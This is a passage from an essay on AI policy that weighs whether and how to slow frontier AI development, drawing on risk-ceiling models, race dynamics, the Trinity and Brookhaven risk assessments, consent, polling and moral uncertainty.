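| A 60–90-day wait after every improvement | 3.5–5 months | 18–26 million | 0.2–0.3 points |

The training delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by about one in 20,000. Better security and a hundred more people working on alignment might well achieve that, although moving those people to alignment would help even without a delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of training and would have spent the six weeks on other work anyway. Outsiders can't easily check this, which is one reason to want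 evaluators inside the company.

Those who want a full stop find the measures far too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and says Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. If six more generations of models lead to a system that nobody can stop, six waits of 14 days add 84 days. This calculation counts only the extra time people would live before the disaster. The delay would be worth far more if researchers learned enough during it to prevent the disaster, but Häggström clearly doesn't expect that.

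Lifland wants companies to pause research on stronger AI as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. He expects that making the risk very small will take many years, not the one or two that Amodei mentions. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he values its benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely.

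Others oppose any slowdown. Barnett thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay would hardly lower the risk. He says slowing a technology requires coercion, and doubts that Britain would have done better to industrialise far more cautiously. Some critics warn that regulation would mainly protect the companies already in the lead. That might be true even if the danger is real, so it is a reason to design the rules carefully, but it doesn't show that delay has no value.

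### How much safety can a year buy?

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can meet both a risk ceiling and a deadline. The ceiling limits the danger in any month. The deadline requires every level of capability to arrive no more than a year later than it would at full speed, because a rival might take the lead if the delay were longer.

The model starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at virtually every intellectual task. At full speed this takes 18 months, with a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control of AI. Gan takes these figures from an example by the AI Futures Project and stresses that they are judgements rather than estimates. The danger at any moment is

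(*h* + *kv*)*e*<sup>−*S*</sup>.

Here *h* is the danger of having the current model, *v* is the speed at which capability rises, *k* is the danger of each unit of progress, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to *S* halves the danger of every later model. The two promises can then conflict:

1. Without safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Researchers must therefore halve its danger nearly six times.
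2. If they used all the available computing power for safety, each halving would take 2.9 months. The whole task would take at least 17.2 months.
3. The deadline gives them 30 months, but they also need some computing power to develop the model.
4. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can keep both promises.

Gan's plan devotes the first year entirely to safety research. Computing power quadruples in that year, so developers can then repeat the original schedule with an eighth of their computers instead of half, and use the rest for safety. The plan fulfills both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed example. Customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If the regulator can be sure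 that research is at least as productive as Gan assumes, a plan that starts with 7.5 months of safety research would reduce this loss to 4.1%.

If losing control means that everyone dies, a cut of 67 percentage points is more than eighty times the highest break-even figure for a one-year delay. Even if the risk at full speed were only 5%, the same proportional cut would lower it to about 0.3%, and a year's delay would still do several times more good than harm in expectation.

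But nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Gan chose the figure for it so that a year's pause at the start would lower the risk from 75% to 40%, which is another judgement from the AI Futures Project. A large safety benefit from delay is therefore built into the model. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the risk, because people live with dangerous models for longer. In that case, one of Gan's rules, which limits capabilities research to 7.7% of computing power, raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

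A monthly ceiling also allows more risk over time than it may seem to. Gan's ceiling is equivalent to a risk of about 4.8% a month, which would compound to 77% over 30 months if the risk stayed at the ceiling.

The model also gives a rule for when to pause. The chance of survival is again *e*<sup>−*H*</sup>, where *H* is the total danger over the period, so a 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to an *H* of 1.386. A month's pause lowers *H* by roughly

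*mA* − *w*,

where *m* is the safety knowledge gained in the month, *A* is the danger still ahead and *w* is the danger of keeping the current model for another month. At the start this comes to 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. It falls below zero just before month 16, when the current model is already dangerous and there is less danger left to prevent.

Bostrom recommends a late pause, but in Gan's main case a year-long pause should start immediately. Waiting about nine months is better if safety research becomes three times as productive over the period and half of what researchers learn at the start loses its value by the end. Even then, the later pause lowers the risk by only three percentage points more than an immediate one.

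### Learning by using and by waiting

Barnett argues that technologies become safe through use, not pauses. People made aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia safer by using them widely, noticing what went wrong and fixing it. He thinks language models have improved in the same way, and he sees no evidence that their good behaviour is a pretence. Wide use is a good way to find faults that do limited damage, as in his examples, but it can't correct a fault that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from it.

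*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. In its model, a technology is either good or bad, and nobody knows which. A company decides in each period how far to expand it and can't reverse the expansion. The company learns by expanding and by waiting, since some side effects take time to appear. It may know more than the regulator, but it is more willing to take risks, because it gets an unusually large share of the gains or bears too little of the harm.

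In each period, the regulator sets a limit at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology directly, and it revises the limit as evidence comes in. The company may choose any level up to the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives society a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the company learns and however much it likes risk. A company that is more eager than society to expand will stay below the limit only if it has seen bad news or expects to learn something important by waiting. In either case, its caution also benefits society.

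Waiting can help even if safety research makes no progress. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a system would kill everyone if deployed at full scale, and a 50% chance that a year of limited use would reveal the danger if it exists. If developers would act on the warning, waiting a year lowers the risk by 2.5 percentage points, to 2.5%. That is about three times the reduction needed to break even.

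The proof covers only the form a limit should take, so the best limit could still be too high to slow anyone down. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where to set it, who should decide and how to enforce it. In hindsight, they think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause was premature, because people have learned a great deal from stronger models, which have not caused significant harm.

### When a rival keeps going

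A company that delays alone may not delay AI at all. Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A commenter on his announcement imagined that a careful company has about an 80% chance of success and its rivals 60%. If the careful company stops and a rival launches on the date it would have launched, the risk of failure rises from 20% to 40%. Even if there were no risk once every company stopped, the careful company would lower the risk by stopping only if it had a better than even chance of persuading its rivals to stop too.

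Häggström rejects this reasoning. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay the disaster, whatever its competitors do. But if the commenter's figures are right, stopping alone would make the disaster more likely. The disagreement depends largely on whether one company is much safer than the others, and on how much its example would influence them.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) extends the same model to three equally careful companies that compete for a commercial prize. Each company takes into account only a third of the danger its own speed creates, and arriving sooner improves its chance of winning. When they race, they finish in 18 months with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint value, they would finish in 69 months with a 6% risk. If the rule can delay AI by only a year,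 the risk is 47%. That is much higher than the 8% in Gan's other paper, because here safety research never gets more than 5% of computing power.

One company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. But if only two companies were racing, they would take 28 months and the risk would be 53%, so a company that left the race permanently might do some good. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each company gains as much from speed as before.

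Companies might also slow down without a law. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that would lose their future profits in a disaster. Danger arises when the leader's AI becomes more capable than current safety methods can handle. Both companies race if the danger is small, but if it is large, the leader waits for safety methods or its rival to catch up. In between, either can happen, depending on what each company expects the other to do. Restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before the other responds. Since the companies care only about lost profits, they may keep racing at a risk that would be far too high if they counted everyone's lives.

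Countries face a similar choice. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is not in a country's own interest, even if that country is likely to win. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches the most competent humans in every kind of intellectual work. They start with the payoffs that supporters of a race seem to have in mind, using numbers that only rank the outcomes, and then revise them.

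| What happens | Payoff to a country, according to supporters of racing | Revised payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

With the original payoffs, racing is better whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a race between two countries is worse than its supporters believe, because haste makes loss of control, misuse and preventive war more likely. They also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else, since rivals might steal its models or sabotage its data centres, and it might lose control of its own AI.

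Even with the revised payoffs, racing is no worse than holding back whatever the rival does, and it is better if the rival races. The argument therefore also depends on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's claim that racing provokes the rival to race. If we take the revised numbers literally, holding back is better when it lowers the rival's chance of racing by more than a third. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, a case they consider unrealistic. They recommend cooperation, and perhaps deterrence, to make a race less likely.

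An agreement to pause becomes harder to keep over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a pause between the United States and China in which inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Computing power continues to grow during the pause, so a country that secretly resumed development in the fifth year would advance faster than if it had done so in the first, and inspectors would have less time to catch it.

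## May anyone accept the risk on everyone's behalf?

AI companies and a few governments choose a level of risk for everybody else, whether the companies race or pause. Small groups of physicists made similar choices before Trinity, the first nuclear test, in 1945, and before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven, on Long Island, in 2000.

### The bomb and the collider

In 1942, Edward Teller asked a few colleagues at Berkeley whether an atomic bomb could set fire to the air. Nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse, so enough heat might start a reaction that spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe headed the bomb project's theoretical division. In an interview in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he recalled working on the problem and finding such a fire "incredibly unlikely".

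Emil Konopinski and others later studied it in more detail. The fire could spread only if each newly heated region of air produced more energy than it lost as radiation. They calculated that the air would lose more than it produced at any temperature, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They left open a "distant probability" that some more complicated kind of burning could sustain itself, and asked for further work.

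Häggström finds that request disturbing, but the report he cites dates from 1946, a year after the test. Bethe said the physicists had settled the question before the test, and that his own worry that day was that the bomb might fizzle.

Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, was apparently less sure. In 1959, the writer Pearl Buck reported that he had set a limit on the chance of catastrophe, above which he would have stopped the test. The physicist Adrian Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, gives the limit as three in a million, while Horgan gives it as one in three million. With about 2.3 billion people then alive, those limits correspond to roughly 7,000 and 800 expected deaths, respectively. Bethe said Buck had misunderstood Compton, but Kent doubts this because Compton never corrected the article. The limit was not based on the calculations,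 which don't yield a probability.

The fear at Brookhaven was that the collider would produce strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might absorb ordinary nuclei until they had consumed the Earth. Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years, so physicists could use the survival of the Moon and stars to put an upper bound on the danger. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, bases its bound on the Moon's survival. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, by Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), bases its bound on the rate at which stars explode. The last column shows each bound multiplied by the six billion people then alive.

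| Evidence | Upper bound over ten years | Expected deaths at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, most favourable assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Moon, intermediate assumptions | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Exploding stars | 2 in 100 million | 120 |

Dar and colleagues concluded that it was safe to run the collider for 500 million years. Kent points out that this misreads their own bound, because an upper bound on the risk of 2 in 100 million per decade adds up to one over 500 million years, which is compatible with near-certain destruction.

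The true risk may be lower than an upper bound, and Kent accepts that it is zero if current theory is right. Jaffe and colleagues relied mainly on theory and declined to say what bound would be acceptable. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), a legal study, also stresses that flaws in these analyses don't imply a high risk. Kent objects that the bounds alone could not justify going ahead, since nobody would have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 people.

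Kent also compares the bounds with British rules on radioactive waste, which allow at most a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing about five people. Applied to six billion people, the same standard allows a yearly risk of about 10<sup>-15</sup>. Some physicists replied that asteroids already pose a risk of around one in a billion a year. Kent answers that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by saying that far more die of natural causes. He concedes that large benefits might justify a looser limit, but then someone has to argue that the benefits are worth the risk, rather than call the risk negligible.

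Kent wants society to agree on limits before anyone proposes a dangerous experiment, with advice from experts who have no stake in it. In the first version of the Brookhaven review, physicists assessing the laboratory's own project wrote that a bound of one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", a phrase they removed after Kent objected. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, has a similar worry about Amodei's plan to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. He expects evaluators to end up applying for jobs at those companies if they earn a fifth as much as the employees they sit beside. He thinks such monitoring works only when a government requires it and can punish companies that resist.

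### The Faust parameter

In *Should GPT exist?*, Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, named the kind of limit that Compton reportedly set. He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote in 2023 that his own might be as high as 2%. A 2% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and it is thousands of times the higher version of Compton's limit.

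A Faust parameter is the highest risk of catastrophe a person would accept, not an estimate of the danger, though some readers took Aaronson's 2% as his estimate. In a later post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson did put the chance that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction at about 2%. He thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, so he favoured going ahead with extreme caution.

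Aaronson has since become much more alarmed. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), written after an AI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, he says Yudkowsky was right about the greatest challenge of our lifetimes. Some of the answers Aaronson hoped for have now arrived without a catastrophe, so anyone who still accepts a 2% risk of one does so only for the remaining answers.

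Häggström warns against applying the parameter afresh to each new model. If each release carries an independent 2% risk, survival is less likely than not after thirty-five releases. Keeping the total risk of those releases to 2% would require a risk of about one in 1,700 for each. All companies would also have to share that total, because a disaster caused by one company's model would kill the other companies' customers too.

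The risks from successive releases may not be independent. Suppose there is a 2% chance that current training methods produce hostile systems, and that any such system would reveal itself at once. Surviving the first release would show that the methods were safe, so the total risk would stay at 2%. But later models are more capable, and a weak model being harmless is poor evidence that a strong one will be.

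Someone with a Faust parameter of 2% and someone with a parameter of zero must live with the same decision. Neither person's parameter is a reason for the other to accept the risk.

### Rights and vetoes

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery, but a surgeon needs the patient's permission, and a competent patient may refuse even an operation that would clearly lengthen their life. According to the rights-based objection, exposing people to a serious risk of death without their permission wrongs them, even if they can expect to gain and nothing goes wrong. A taxi driver who jumps the bridge while his passengers shout at him to stop wrongs them even if he lands safely. This objection concerns who may decide, so calculating the expected benefits cannot answer it.

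The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small the probability of violating someone's rights must be before taking the chance no longer violates them. A right against every risk would forbid driving, because drivers expose pedestrians to a slight risk without asking them. Limiting the right to serious risks requires a threshold, which is difficult to set.

Consent has a further problem, which Häggström takes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Giving everyone a veto leads to moral gridlock, because someone will object to almost any large project. Without a veto, Hansson says, it is wrong to call the arrangement informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Nobody can opt out of extinction the way a patient can refuse surgery, and small children and people not yet born cannot consent at all.

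Vetoes could also block a delay. Aaronson asks what right anyone has to take generative AI away from people now that they have seen what it can do. Someone dying of a disease that faster progress might have cured never agreed to wait. If that person could veto the delay and someone else could veto the launch, neither launching nor delaying would be permissible.

A defender of rights can reply that killing someone violates their rights, but failing to invent a cure for them does not. On this view, a person who refuses the risk has a stronger claim than one who wants to take it. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because a ban would also forcibly stop willing patients and developers. But those patients can't take this gamble without exposing everyone else to it.

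### What could replace unanimous consent?

Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. In his criticism of Bostrom and Amodei, he asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and for elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. Requiring a majority would prevent a handful of objectors from stopping everything, but a majority that expects large benefits could still impose the danger on a minority that expects none. National elections would not be enough. Americans, for example, are about 4% of humanity, so even a unanimous American vote would leave out most of the world.

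A developer would have to compensate people before the launch. At Jones's price of $100,000 for a 1% risk of death, it would owe about 340 million Americans a total of $34 trillion, which is more than the country produces in a year. Sending people money also doesn't mean they have agreed to the risk, and some may refuse at any price.

Hansson proposes that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic fits this fairly well, since most people both impose its risks and bear them, and nearly everyone benefits from roads. AI fits it badly so far, because a few companies create the risk, everyone bears it, and a farmer in a poor country has no guarantee of receiving the cures or the income. Sharing the benefits widely would make the arrangement fairer, but the farmer would still have no say in how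 much risk to take.

People might also accept a general rule because they gain from it overall. Someone may lose from a new bridge but gain from the next twenty projects, which gives them reason to give up a veto over each project. This works because individual losses are limited and later gains can make up for them. Extinction would leave no later projects to compensate anyone. A rule that everyone had reason to accept would therefore have to limit the total extinction risk from all projects, and someone would have to track that total.

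Of these four alternatives, only majority approval involves asking people what they want. The others rely on someone else's judgement about what people would gain or ought to accept.

### What Americans tell pollsters

No country has held a vote on superintelligence, but the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building it, surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. In *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025), the institute reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and only 5% supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits the 64% into 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it and 34% who would allow it once it was confirmed that people could make it safe and control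 it.

Polls by organisations that don't campaign on the issue have found similar results. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey from the same month in which more than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

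In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents said they were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

These results are good evidence that most Americans don't approve of the present pace, so AI companies can't claim to have their consent. They are much weaker evidence about how much risk people would accept. Concern about a threat doesn't show whether someone would tolerate a risk of 1% or one in a million, and people who want proof of safety may mean very different things by proof. To learn someone's Faust parameter, a pollster would have to offer a choice, such as launching now at a 5% risk or in five years at 2%, and say how many people might die of curable diseases during the wait.

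Small changes in a question can also change what people seem to want. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Yet Future of Life Institute's *FLI Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) found that just under two-thirds of respondents favoured an immediate pause until developers prove advanced AI is safe, and nearly three-quarters favoured slow, heavily regulated development. If the same people answered both questions, at least a third of them supported both proposals.

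Campaigners can read even more into such answers. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, says "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The accompanying poll found that 5% supported the status quo. The other 95% did not necessarily oppose a race, since some may have had no opinion or wanted a race with more rules.

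### When moral theories disagree

Even a perfectly informed public would disagree about whether possible future people count, and a single decision-maker may be unsure too. One response is to maximise expected moral value. This means weighting the value each moral theory gives an act by one's confidence in that theory, as one would weight possible outcomes by their probability.

Suppose that AI would prevent all 62 million deaths a year, and that waiting one year would cut the risk of extinction by half a percentage point and waiting ten years by one point. Suppose also that 10<sup>16</sup> people could live in the future and that nothing else threatens humanity in the meantime. The table gives the lives gained or lost compared with launching now.

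| | Wait one year | Wait ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Only existing people count | −22 million | −540 million |
| Impersonal view | +50 trillion | +100 trillion |

Someone who is 60% confident that only existing people count might simply follow that view and launch now. If they instead assign the other 40% to the impersonal view and maximise expected moral value, they should wait ten years. This holds even if they give the impersonal view only one chance in 50,000, because so much more value is at stake on that view.

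As in Pascal's mugging, enormous stakes can decide the answer even when they depend on a moral theory that is unlikely to be true. A view on which most future lives would be miserable could favour extinction with equally large numbers at stake, so the answer might depend on a tiny difference in confidence between two extreme views. The calculation also assumes that a life has the same value on both theories, though they share no common unit. It has no obvious way to include a right that nobody may ever violate. Treating a violation as infinitely bad would override everything else, while leaving it out would ignore the right.

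In 2009, Bostrom described the moral parliament, an alternative he was developing with Toby Ord. Each moral theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to one's confidence in it, and the delegates bargain and vote. A theory gets no extra seats for assigning larger values to outcomes. To stop a 60% majority from winning every vote, the delegates bargain as if a lottery would decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the vote.

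In the example, if the delegates failed to agree, there would be a 60% chance of launching now and a 40% chance of waiting ten years. Delegates who count only existing people would expect to lose 216 million lives, and those who hold the impersonal view would expect to gain 40 trillion. With a one-year wait, the first group would lose 22 million and the second would gain 50 trillion. Both groups prefer this, so the parliament chooses a short delay.

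Delegates for a rights-based theory might support either date in return for a public vote before the launch. Delegates for the impersonal view could give way on other issues, such as how much to spend on present poverty, to get a longer delay. Each theory's delegates therefore have limited influence overall, but they can concentrate it where they think the most is at stake.

The parliament is less precise than the arithmetic makes it look. Bostrom and Ord did not settle exactly how the delegates should bargain, and the outcome depends on which options the delegates have. If they could not choose to wait one year and had nothing else to trade, the 60% majority would vote to launch now.
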